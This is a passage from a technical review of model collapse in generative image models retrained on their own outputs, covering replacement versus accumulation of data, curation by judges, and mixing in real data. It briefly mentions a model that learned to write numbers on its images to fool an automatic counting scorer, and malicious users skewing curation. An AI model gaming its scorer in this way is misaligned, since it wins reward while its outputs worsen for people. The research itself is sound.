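Retraining on a finite sample can remove rare kinds of images even when everything else works perfectly. If one in every 1,000 of a model's images has a particular style, a random batch of 1,000 images will contain no example of it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a batch loses the style, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back.

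Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a version of this for a generator that is just a bell curve. Each round draws a sample of numbers from the current curve, estimates their mean and spread, and uses those estimates to define the next curve. The spread shrinks towards zero whatever the starting point, though more slowly with larger samples. With 10 numbers per round, the expected standard deviation falls by about 2.7% each round, which leaves 6% of it after 100 rounds. With 1,000 numbers per round, it falls by only about 2.5% over all 100 rounds.

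Fitting errors accumulate because each model learns the previous model's mistakes as part of the data. If a generator draws slightly smeared hands, the next model is trained only on smeared hands and adds mistakes of its own.

Even without deliberate selection, the settings used for sampling may favor whatever the model already produces most often. Developers rarely sample from exactly the distribution that the model has learned, because likelier outputs tend to look better. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that in language models, low temperature and similar settings remove rare cases from the text that becomes the next training set. Classifier-free guidance can have the same effect on images. Suppose a model has learned to answer a prompt with 60% photographs and 40% drawings, and the sampler squares those odds, so that 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1.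 If every new model learns the resulting shares perfectly and uses the same sampler, the share of photographs rises to 69% in the first round, 84% in the second and 96% in the third.

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a text-to-image diffusion model on its own images, using four small datasets. Guidance strength had by far the largest effect of the settings they varied. After some rounds, weak guidance (a factor of 1.0) produced blurry images and strong guidance (7.5) produced saturated, repetitive ones. A value in between degraded the images least.

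### The first demonstrations

Shumailov and colleagues circulated their results in 2023, a year before *Nature* published them. In their image experiment, they repeatedly tuned a variational autoencoder (VAE) on its own samples. A VAE is an older kind of generator that compresses an image into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it. Their VAE generated handwritten digits like those in MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures. After a handful of rounds, the digits blurred into one another. The researchers found a similar decline in language models.

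Also in 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues named the problem "model autophagy disorder", or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. They compared loops that used only generated images, loops that kept a fixed set of real images, and loops that added new real images in every round. They concluded that quality or variety declines unless each round adds enough new real data. That would be a problem for retraining a generator in rounds, because the procedure is meant to work without new photographs.

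### Keeping the original data

Bertrand and colleagues replied that the old real images can be enough. In their loop, the training set always contains all the real images, plus λ generated ones for each real one. They consider a model that starts close to the best one its network can represent, and they first assume unlimited samples. Repeated retraining then brings the weights back to that best model if

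$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here ε is the distance between the best model and the real data. The number α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L limits how much that sharpness can vary from one image to another. If the best model matches the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so generated images must make up less than a third of the training set. In that case, at λ = 1/4, an error in the weights shrinks to about a third of its size with every round. With finite samples, the weights stay near their best values but don't reach them.

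The condition guarantees stability, but a loop that doesn't meet it may also be stable. Bertrand and colleagues tested this with EDM, a strong diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 (50,000 tiny photographs) and FFHQ (70,000 faces, at 64 by 64 pixels). Each round continued from the last round's weights. On CIFAR-10, the loop was stable at every λ they tried up to 1, where half the data is generated. On FFHQ, it was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Training on generated images alone made the results diverge on both datasets.

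They also measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers. In the EDM models, precision fell from round to round while recall rose. In a different type of generator trained on CIFAR-10, precision rose and recall fell. These loops therefore usually reduce variety, but not always.

Bohacek and Farid got less encouraging results when they retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own outputs, in an experiment that Vats and colleagues summarise. After five rounds the model's faces were badly distorted and looked alike, even when only 3% of the training images were generated. Further training on real images alone repaired only part of the damage. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the model already fits the real images in the loop about as well as it can. A general-purpose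 generator tuned on faces may start far from that point. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat one third as a safe limit.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

Another reply concerns what happens to old generated data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that most earlier experiments threw away the previous round's data, whereas data on the internet pile up. They compared the two policies in linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. The true relationship has d coefficients, each round adds T data points with noise of variance σ², and every model generates the next batch of labels. If each batch replaces the last one, the error after n rounds is

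$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the batches accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would if the model were fitted to that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. However many batches are added, the 1/i² factors sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.64.

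More data could explain the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop whose training set grows at the same rate but contains only new output from the latest model. The fractions are then roughly 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

| Model number | Replace the data | Replace with a growing generated set (approximate) | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
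| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. In the last column, the original data make up only 1% of the hundredth model's training set, yet the error has almost stopped growing. A low share of real data evidently does not ruin a model by itself, provided that the older data are kept. The drawback is that the training set becomes 100 times as large.

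Real generators followed the pattern less closely. In a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules, the test error stayed roughly constant for eight rounds when data accumulated. Replacing the data raised the error sharply, with almost all of the increase in the first round of training on generated data. A VAE trained on photographs of celebrities eventually produced the same face over and over when its data was replaced. Accumulating data only slowed the decline. With accumulation, the VAE still varied major features such as gender, but it stopped producing glasses and accessories.

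Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, while others mean shrinkage to one type of output, or the build-up of artifacts. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper led by Alemohammad, makes a more useful distinction between mitigating the damage and preventing it. A loop mitigates the damage if its distance from the real data levels off above the first model's distance, and prevents it only if the final distance is no greater than the first model's. By this standard, accumulation in the regression example is mitigation, because the error settles at 1.64 times its starting value. The paper reports that nobody had yet found a closed loop that prevented the damage without outside knowledge.

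### A hundred rounds on generated digits

Most of these experiments stop after a few rounds. Vats and colleagues retrained diffusion models for more rounds and used no real images after the first. In each later round they trained a new model from scratch on 50,000 images generated in the previous round. They ran 100 rounds on MNIST twice, once with a model that received the digit's label as an input and once with a model that did not. They also ran 10 rounds with labels on ImageNet-5, a set of about 50,000 colour photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds.

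They used FID to measure both local drift, between each round's images and the previous round's, and cumulative drift, between each round's images and the original data.

With labels, the MNIST loop changed quickly for about 40 rounds, then slowly, and both local and cumulative drift levelled off after about 90. The digits remained recognisable but converged on repetitive templates. Without labels, local drift fell steeply during the first 30 rounds, while cumulative drift kept rising almost linearly until the end. More and more digits came out incomplete, and the digit 4 disappeared around round 87. This loop had not settled after 100 rounds, as each round's images still differed noticeably from those of the round before.

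The photographs degraded much more. Nearly all the classes were losing their meaning by the fifth round, and by the tenth the pictures were close to random noise with a few faint outlines. Both drift measures had nearly stopped changing by then, so a plateau can simply mean that the pictures have little content left to lose.

Vats and colleagues explain the results by treating the loop as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. They argue that the random noise in diffusion sampling lets the chain reach any image from any other, so its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started. The images vary along fewer and fewer independent directions, an effect they call neural resonance after the way a room's echoes reinforce a few frequencies. Their detailed proof covers a fixed generator, and they extend the argument more loosely to retrained ones. They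 attribute the gap between digits and photographs to compressibility, since digits can be described with far fewer dimensions. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in resolution and colour, and the experiments used different networks.

A third variant froze the generator and fed features of its images back in as inputs for the next batch. On MNIST, the images lost detail over 250 rounds. On ImageNet-5, they became jumbles of objects within 50 rounds, though they kept rough signs of their class. As with FABRIC, the outputs drifted even though the weights never changed.

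### Moving the weights the other way

If self-training damages a model in a predictable direction, one could try going in the opposite direction. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, do exactly this. They generate some images with a trained model, briefly fine-tune a copy on them, and then compute new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_r - w(\theta_s - \theta_r)$$

Here $\theta_r$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_s$ for the weights after self-training, and $w$ for a positive number that sets how far the weights move from $\theta_r$ in the direction opposite to self-training. If self-training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then $w = 1$ moves it from 0.50 to 0.48.

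The explanation goes back to samplers that favour typical images. Training on such images makes the typical ones even likelier, whereas real data, which include the rare ones, would push the weights roughly the other way. Let s be the inner product of the gradients of the loss on real and on generated images. It is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. After self-training with a small step of size α, the correction changes the loss on real data by approximately

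$$w\alpha s + \tfrac{1}{2}(w\alpha)^2 z$$

where z measures how the loss curves in that direction. When s is negative, a small w lowers the loss. If the loss curves upwards, a large w makes the second term dominate, so the best value lies in between, at −s/(αz). Alemohammad and colleagues prove that s is negative if the model is already good and its sampler favours likely images. With a sampler that favours unlikely images, s would typically be positive and the correction would do harm.

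| Generator and data | Own images used | FID before | FID after | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.75% |
| EDM, FFHQ faces | 18,000 | 2.39 | 1.12 | 0.85% |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 3.5 | 2.32 | 3.2% |
| xAR-L, ImageNet | 750,000 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.36% |

Flow matching models generate images by predicting velocity, and xAR-L builds an image piece by piece. The gains are large for so little training. In a further test that supports the explanation, Alemohammad and colleagues replaced the model's own images with corrupted real photographs. FID did not improve, so moving away from arbitrary bad data is not enough.

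In the CIFAR-10 model, precision fell steadily as w grew, while recall rose to a peak near the best FID and then fell. The correction recovers variety but loses some realism, which a developer who wants every picture to look good might not accept. The method trains on no new real images, but it still relies on real images indirectly, because the researchers chose w by its FID, which compares the outputs with real images. They applied the correction only once, so their results do not show what would happen over many rounds.

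### The same loop with and without a filter

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares selected and unselected training most directly. The generator was a VAE rather than a diffusion model, and it started from only 500 real MNIST digits. In each round, it generated new images, and a separate verifier network estimated the probability that each one was real. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of images of each digit from 0 to 9 and retrained the generator on those. Selecting within each digit prevented the easy digits from crowding out the rest.

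After 40 rounds, the best model trained on filtered outputs had an FID of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real digits. The unfiltered loop had the same starting point but deteriorated severely.

Yi and colleagues argue that the filter works because it adds outside information. Their best verifier was trained on 60,000 real images and the generator on 500, so each decision to keep or reject a digit passed on a little of what the verifier had learned. Two other experiments fit this explanation. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID.

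Anyone who has 60,000 real digits can do better than the headline result by training the generator on them directly. Filtering makes more sense when the judge can provide information that isn't available as training data. For example, a person may be able to recognise a good picture without being able to draw one.

The judge's estimate of the truth also determines where the generator ends up in the long run. Yi and colleagues analyse this in linear regression, with a judge, or verifier, that accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to its own estimate, which they call its knowledge center. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the true value is 0.3 and the generator produces numbers scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's estimate is 0, and it accepts anything between −1 and 1. The accepted numbers average about 0.28, so the first round of retraining reduces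 the generator's error from 0.7 to about 0.02. After the second round the generator's average is about 0.08, and it then approaches 0, so the error climbs back towards 0.3.

Yi and colleagues prove that the regression loop behaves this way in general. Apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model's distance from the verifier's estimate shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. In their simulations, a stricter verifier made the loop converge faster, but to the same point. Without a filter, only noise moves the model. The theory assumes a true answer that the verifier knows imperfectly. With human taste there may be no such answer, and the theory of curated loops is instead about which images a fixed preference favours in the end.

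The digits showed the same reversal on one measure. In a separate set of 50-round runs, Yi and colleagues tracked a standard estimate of how well the VAE accounted for real test images, where lower is better. The estimate improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for a model trained on all the real data. FID kept improving in the later rounds, and the digits became sharper and cleaner. The verifier selected for realism in individual digits but not for variety across them, so it rejected harder-to-draw forms more often than others.

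## Theory of repeated selection by one fixed preference

Without selection, retraining a model on its own outputs gives it no direction in which to improve. Bertrand concludes in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data* that such loops don't collapse if they include enough real data, but that they need curation to improve. Ferbach and colleagues work out the effect of curation mathematically, assuming that the network reproduces its training data exactly, that every round has unlimited images, and that the judge's reward never changes. These assumptions remove the sampling and fitting errors that degrade unselected loops, so any remaining change in the model is due to selection.

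### From choices to a new distribution

Take a single prompt, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model answers it with image $x$. For each choice, the model draws K images independently, and the judge picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The winner can occupy any of the K places in the pool, and all the places are equivalent. The probability that the winner is $x$ is therefore K times the probability that $x$ comes first and wins, which is $p(x)H(x)$, where

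$$H(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{r(x_1)-r(x)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})-r(x)}}\right]$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_{K-1}$ are the rivals in the pool, and the expectation averages over the model's random draws of them.

A model that fits the winners perfectly generates images with exactly the winners' probabilities. If the developer trains on the winners alone, one round therefore gives

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,H(x)$$

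An image with $H = 1.2$ becomes 20% more common, and one with $H = 0.8$ becomes 20% less common. The average of $H$ over the model's outputs is always 1, so some images can become more common only if others become less common.

$H$ can never exceed $K$. An image that makes up a fraction $p$ of the output fills an average of $Kp$ places in each pool, so even if it were chosen from every pool in which it appeared, it would make up at most a fraction $Kp$ of the choices. Pairwise choices can therefore at most double an image's share in a round, and a Midjourney-style pool of four can at most quadruple it. With pools of four, a kind of image that starts at one in a billion needs at least 15 rounds to become common, however strongly the judge prefers it.

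### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the images are of type A and the rest are of type B, and the judge prefers A to B 75% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3. With pairs, the winner is an A if both images are A, which has probability $p^2$, or if the pair is mixed, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, and the A wins. The new share of A is

$$p^2 + 0.75\times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.5\,p(1-p)$$

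The first round takes A from 10% to 14.5%. The table also gives the shares for larger pools, using the same reward gap.

| Rounds | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 18.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 32.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 28.9% | 50.9% | 75% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 84.8% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The judge picks the less-liked image from a quarter of the mixed pairs, yet type B has nearly disappeared after ten rounds. Noise in the choices slows the growth of type A's share but doesn't stop it. With pairs, A gains about 11 percentage points in the first two rounds, then climbs faster, from 29% to 75% between the third round and the seventh. A developer who checked for lost variety only after the first two rounds could easily underestimate the later loss.

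### Each round weakens the KL penalty

With a very large pool, the rivals' average $e^{r}$ is practically the same in every pool, and the formula for $H$ becomes much simpler:

$$H(x) \to \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round then multiplies the probability of every image by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same shape as $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, the solution to the KL-limited objective behind DPO, which *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) also states for diffusion models. The two formulas coincide when the original model is the reference and $\beta = 1/t$. As Ferbach and colleagues point out, this is surprising, because the developer has only trained on the winners and has never computed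 a reward or a divergence.

Seen this way, each round is a KL-limited update with $\beta = 1$ relative to the previous model. Relative to the original model, $\beta$ is 1 after the first round, 1/2 after the second and 1/10 after the tenth. The procedure doesn't stop the penalty from weakening further, so a developer who decides when to stop is in effect choosing $\beta$. Black and colleagues doubted that a KL penalty would help their reinforcement learning method much more than stopping early. With perfect training on winners from large pools, stopping early is equivalent to applying a KL penalty.

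Real pools are small, so the match is only approximate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same choice rule for language models and proves that the KL divergence between the winners and the exponential formula shrinks in proportion to 1/K. No better rate is possible in general. In the first round of the example, the divergence is 0.038 for pairs and 0.013 for pools of four. Small pools also move the model more slowly. Ten rounds of pairwise choices shift the split between A and B as much as 4.7 rounds with very large pools, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.21 instead of 0.1.

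If the reward has two levels, every possible split between them is the best for some $\beta$, but with more levels, small pools generally produce a model that is not quite the best for any $\beta$.

This approximation does not cover a judge who always picks the best image. For that case, the same analysis of soft best-of-n sampling cites an upper bound of $\log K - (K-1)/K$ on the KL divergence between the model before and after one round. The bound is 0.19 for pairs and 0.64 for pools of four.

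### Why the reward rises and its variance vanishes

If all the images in a pool are equally good, it makes no difference which one the judge picks. Selection works only on differences in reward, and Ferbach and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward that the original model can reach. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{next}}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

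Each round raises the average of $e^{r}$, which gives the best images more weight than a plain average of $r$. In the example, $e^{r}$ is 3 for type A and 1 for type B, so the average is $1 + 2p$ and the variance is $4p(1-p)$. The update raises the average by $p(1-p)$, a quarter of the variance, which is more than the sixth that the inequality guarantees. The first round raises the average from 1.2 to 1.29. The gain per round grows until the two types are equally common, then shrinks as B disappears.

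The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, and every round raises it by at least a fixed fraction of the current variance. The sum of the variances over all rounds is therefore finite, so the variance must shrink to zero.

The variance here is that of the reward, not of the images. $H$ depends on an image only through its reward, so two images that the judge likes equally keep the same relative frequency in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the original distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward. If half of the type A images are watercolours and the judge is indifferent to the medium, half of the final model's images are still watercolours.

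That protection is limited in practice, because people are rarely exactly indifferent and an automatic scorer gives practically every image a slightly different score. The convergence proof also requires that the original model produces top-reward images with positive probability. If its images can score arbitrarily close to the maximum but have zero probability of reaching it, the average score still approaches the maximum, but the model concentrates on an ever smaller group of images.

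The limit also doesn't show how quickly the model approaches it. Suppose the judge prefers A to B only 51% of the time. The update becomes $p + 0.02\,p(1-p)$, and A needs about 110 rounds to grow from 10% to half of the output, compared with five rounds in the original example. Few developers run a loop for nearly that many rounds. When a judge has only a slight preference about a feature, the model's state after ten rounds is more informative than its final state.

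A small change in the reward can also completely change the final state. If the judge prefers A 51% of the time, A eventually makes up all of the outputs, but at 49% it disappears. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves in general that a loop trained only on its winners is unstable in this sense. An automatic scorer that agrees with people almost perfectly can therefore still lead the loop to a completely different final state than people would.

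### Mixing in original data

Adding reference data to every round changes the outcome. With $s$ for the curated share, the update becomes

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p(x)H(x)$$

In the example, the reference data contain 10% type A, so every round pulls the share of A back towards 10% while selection pushes it up. The share settles where these two effects balance.

| Curated share | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
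|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 12.8% | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| One half | 17.1% | 27.3% | 36.8% |
| Three quarters | 47.4% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With pairs and a curated share of one third, A ends up less than three percentage points above its starting share, however many rounds the developer runs. Including the original data preserves variety but prevents most of the improvement. The table also shows that the outcome depends on pool size as well as the curated share. When the curated share is one half, A's final share is more than twice as large with very large pools as with pairs.

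Including the original data in training also removes the extreme sensitivity to the reward. If the judge chooses from pairs of outputs and the curated outputs make up one third of the training data, the model ends with 10.1% type A when the judge prefers A 51% of the time, and 9.9% when the judge prefers A 49% of the time.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two guarantees for mixed data, both for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The first is that the reward stays above its starting level in every later round:

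$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}] + s(1-s)^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

This guarantee holds for any curated share between zero and one, but it doesn't predict the size of the improvement well. In the example with pairs and a curated share of one third, the guaranteed rise in the average of $e^{r}$ is 0.009, while the actual rise is 0.056 once the share has settled. The guaranteed rise is largest at a curated share of one third and then falls, although the true reward in the example keeps rising with the share, so the formula is unsuitable for choosing the mixture.

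The second guarantee limits how far the model can move. If the curated share is below 1/K, then in every round

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \log\frac{1-s}{1-Ks}$$

The condition requires $s$ to be below one half for pairs and below one quarter for pools of four. The proof uses the cap on $H$, which means that selection can multiply an image's frequency by at most $K$. Suppose no image is more than $c$ times as common as in the reference data. After the next round, no image is more than $(1-s) + sKc$ times as common as in the reference data. If $c = (1-s)/(1-Ks)$, this expression equals $c$, so the limit carries over from each round to the next.

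For pairs and a curated share of one third, $c$ is 2, so no image can become more than twice as common as it was, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The actual divergence in the example is about 0.004, because a 75% preference is far weaker than the certain win the proof allows for.

Of the combinations in the table that mix in original data, only pairs at one third meets the condition. The others settle too, so a model can settle without meeting the condition, but this proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

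Zhao and colleagues prove that the model also converges under the same condition, which a bound on the distance doesn't show by itself. If two models differ slightly, their winners differ with a probability of at most $K$ times that difference, because each of the $K$ draws could differ. The winners make up only a share $s$ of the training data, so each round multiplies the difference by at most $Ks$. When $Ks$ is below 1, all starting models converge to the same final one. For pools of unlimited size, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence at any curated share below one, provided the original model produces some top-reward images. They leave the question open for finite pools with a curated share of $1/K$ or more.

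Retraining on selected images moves even a model that matches the real data perfectly away from that data, because the chosen images differ from it whenever the judge prefers some images to others. Without selection, retraining leaves such a model unchanged. For that case, Ferbach and colleagues prove a separate theorem that extends the stability result of Bertrand and colleagues, allowing more than a third of the data to be generated if the model can fit the real data closely enough.

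Ferbach and colleagues also suggest, without proving it, that keeping the training data from all earlier rounds could make a curated loop more stable and preserve some variance in the reward. In the two-type example, this only delays A's takeover. If every round adds an equally large batch of winners to the original data, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and A needs well over 100 rounds instead of five to reach half of the output. A still takes over eventually because the original data also shrink as a fraction of the total.

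### Experiments on clusters and small photographs

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on a diffusion model that generates points in a plane. The real points formed eight clusters. The reward was constant within a radius of 1 around the centre of one cluster and fell with distance beyond that. In each round, the model generated 10,000 points, and the researchers kept the winners of 5,000 pairwise choices and then trained a new model from scratch. Over five rounds, the output collapsed onto the favoured cluster. When half of the training data were real, the favoured cluster became denser but the others survived. This run was stable, but the guarantee did not cover it, because with pairwise choices a curated share of one half lies exactly on the edge of the KL condition.

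The larger test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The generator was a flow matching model trained on the 50,000 training images. In each round it generated 50,000 images, the selection kept 2,500, and training continued from the last round's weights. The rewards came from a classifier with 92.4% accuracy. In the first experiment, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to generating airplanes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same drift when nobody manipulates the curation.

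The test confirms the direction of the effect, but its judge had much stronger preferences than people are likely to have when comparing several pictures made by the same model for the same prompt. With a reward gap of 5, the judge prefers a clear airplane to a clear non-airplane in more than 99% of pairs.

The second experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class. This reward did not explicitly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes, and their shares grew over 20 rounds while others shrank. Three separate runs gave similar results. A quality filter can skew the subject matter in the same way if some subjects tend to score higher than others.

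In the third experiment, the researchers kept the confidence reward but mixed in real images, so that curated images made up one third of the data. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose at first and then levelled off, as in the worked example. Whether the KL guarantee covers this run depends on the pool size, which the paper doesn't give. At a curated share of one third, the guarantee would hold only for pools of two. If each of the 50,000 images entered only one pool, the 2,500 winners would imply pools of 20, and the guarantee would hold only below a curated share of 5%. In that case, the result would be encouraging evidence that mixing works at curated shares well above those for which it has been proved to work.

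FID, the distance from real photographs, got much worse in both experiments without real images, but precision, the share of images that look realistic, rose in all three experiments. The researchers attribute most of the worsening in FID to the unequal classes rather than to worse pictures. A developer who looked only at individual pictures would probably have judged the loops a success. The tests were small because 20 rounds took about 22 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

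### When the judge's taste moves too

A fixed reward assumes that people's preferences stay the same however many of the model's images they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, the judge's taste moves slightly towards the average features of the latest model's output after every round. If training uses only chosen images, any distinguishable kind of image can then become the final one, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the judge's taste. With a fixed reward, the final image is always the one the judge likes best.

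Their CIFAR-10 runs show how much the judge's starting taste matters. When the judge initially liked airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially liked cats, cats took over. However, these runs barely test the new element, a changing taste. The taste moved only 1% of the way toward its target each round, so after 20 rounds at least 82% of its weight still came from the starting taste. A judge with a fixed preference would have produced much the same result. The researchers did vary the speed, and report that this mainly changed how fast the taste moved, while the lock-in remained.

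Real images again stabilised the loop, and when they made up 90% of the training data, the class shares stayed nearly equal from either starting taste. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single final state, but their sufficient condition is much stricter than the experiment needed. At the strength of preference used, it requires the curated share to be below one part in ten billion, while the run was stable at 10%. They acknowledge that the constants in the condition reflect the worst case.

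The composition of the reference data matters as well as the amount. In one test, the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output each, with a judge who initially liked airplanes. A reference set with equal numbers of all ten classes achieved this at a curated share of 20% but not at 50%, where the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. A set weighted towards those four kept them all above 8% at a curated share of 67%. At the paper's assumed prices for collecting each class, it cost a third less than the evenly mixed set that succeeded. A developer who knows which classes the judge tends to neglect can therefore use a larger curated share.

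The fixed-reward theory also assumes a single judge, or a crowd that behaves like one. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that several competing rewards can preserve more than one kind of image.

### Imperfect fitting, finite samples and new images

The update $p(x)H(x)$ describes a network that copies the winners' distribution exactly, but real networks follow it less closely. For the judge who liked airplanes, the large-pool formula predicts a jump from 10% to about 94% in one round, but Wei and colleagues observed a gradual rise over 20 rounds. The selection may explain part of the difference, because it kept half of the 10,000 candidates, and only about 1,000 of the 10,000 were airplanes in the first round. The network also trained for only 1,000 steps per round. The theory therefore predicts the direction of drift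 better than the number of rounds it takes.

Imperfect fitting also adds faults that were not in the winners, such as smeared textures or saturated colours. The judge can remove a fault only by picking cleaner candidates, so a fault that appears equally in every candidate passes into the next training set. The proofs leave out this decay, so the rising reward they predict is no evidence that it won't happen in practice.

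Finite batches often lose rare images that people prefer, though with unlimited samples these images could never disappear. For example, suppose one kind of image makes up one in 10,000 outputs and beats the rest 75% of the time. After one pairwise round, its expected share rises to 1.5 in 10,000, and in theory it eventually takes over. But a batch of 2,500 winners has a 69% chance of containing no example of it. A developer who trains only on such batches will often lose the best images before they spread, and the loop will then settle on more ordinary ones.

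Chance also affects the proportions of images that the judge likes equally. In the theory, these proportions stay constant because selection favours none of the images over the others. With finite batches, they drift at random, and once a kind of image has vanished, selection cannot restore it. For loops without selection, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable if the number of samples per round is fixed. If the number grows fast enough, the error can stay as close as desired to the first model's error, but never falls below it. Larger batches should therefore help to preserve the watercolours in the earlier example, though the proof does not cover loops with selection.

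In the theory, selection only changes how often the model produces images it could already produce. An image with probability zero still has probability zero after multiplication by $H$. If the original model never draws a correct hand, the loop will never produce one, and no image can earn a higher reward than the best one the original model could produce. Real training is less restricted, since a network can combine features from different selected images into a picture that its predecessor would practically never have drawn. The resulting images could be better than the theory allows, or strange.

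Strange pictures matter most when the judge is an automatic scorer. A diffusion model gives almost every possible picture a tiny probability, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that the model will end up producing only the picture the scorer rates highest, even if that picture is a pattern of noise. The cap on $H$ makes such a picture slow to emerge, and finite batches will probably never contain it. But a network can also learn a misleading pattern gradually, as when Black and colleagues' model learned to write numbers on its pictures, which caused the model that counted the animals to miscount.

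Ferbach and colleagues define the reward as whatever drives the choices, and they prove that this reward goes up. Their theory has no second standard, so a loop that earns higher scores from a flawed scorer counts as a complete success even if its pictures get worse for people. Yi and colleagues, by contrast, could measure a verifier's bias because their regression had a correct answer to compare it with.

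## Theory of conflicting judges and interacting models

When a model is retrained only on images chosen by a single unchanging judge, its outputs drift towards that judge's favourites. In practice, the choices usually come from several sources. Users disagree with one another, and some click carelessly or in bad faith. A company may also apply its own filter, and one company's images can end up in another's training data. Researchers have extended the theory to each of these cases, and the results depend heavily on how the competing choices combine.

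### Careless and malicious choices

Wei and Zhang, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a fraction $\phi$ of the choices comes from malicious users. These users follow a reward $\tilde r$ of their own, while everyone else follows the honest reward $r$. If the model trains only on chosen images, one round gives

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\big[(1-\phi)\,H_r(x) + \phi\,H_{\tilde r}(x)\big]$$

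Here $H_r$ is the selection factor from the single-judge theory, computed with the honest reward, and $H_{\tilde r}$ is the same factor computed with the malicious reward.

Random clicks slow the loop but can't reverse its direction. In the earlier two-type example with pairs, where honest users prefer A to B 75% of the time, A's share $p$ grows by $0.5\,p(1-p)$ per round. If a fifth of the choices are random clicks, the growth falls to $0.4\,p(1-p)$, and A takes about six rounds instead of five to climb from 10% to half of the output.

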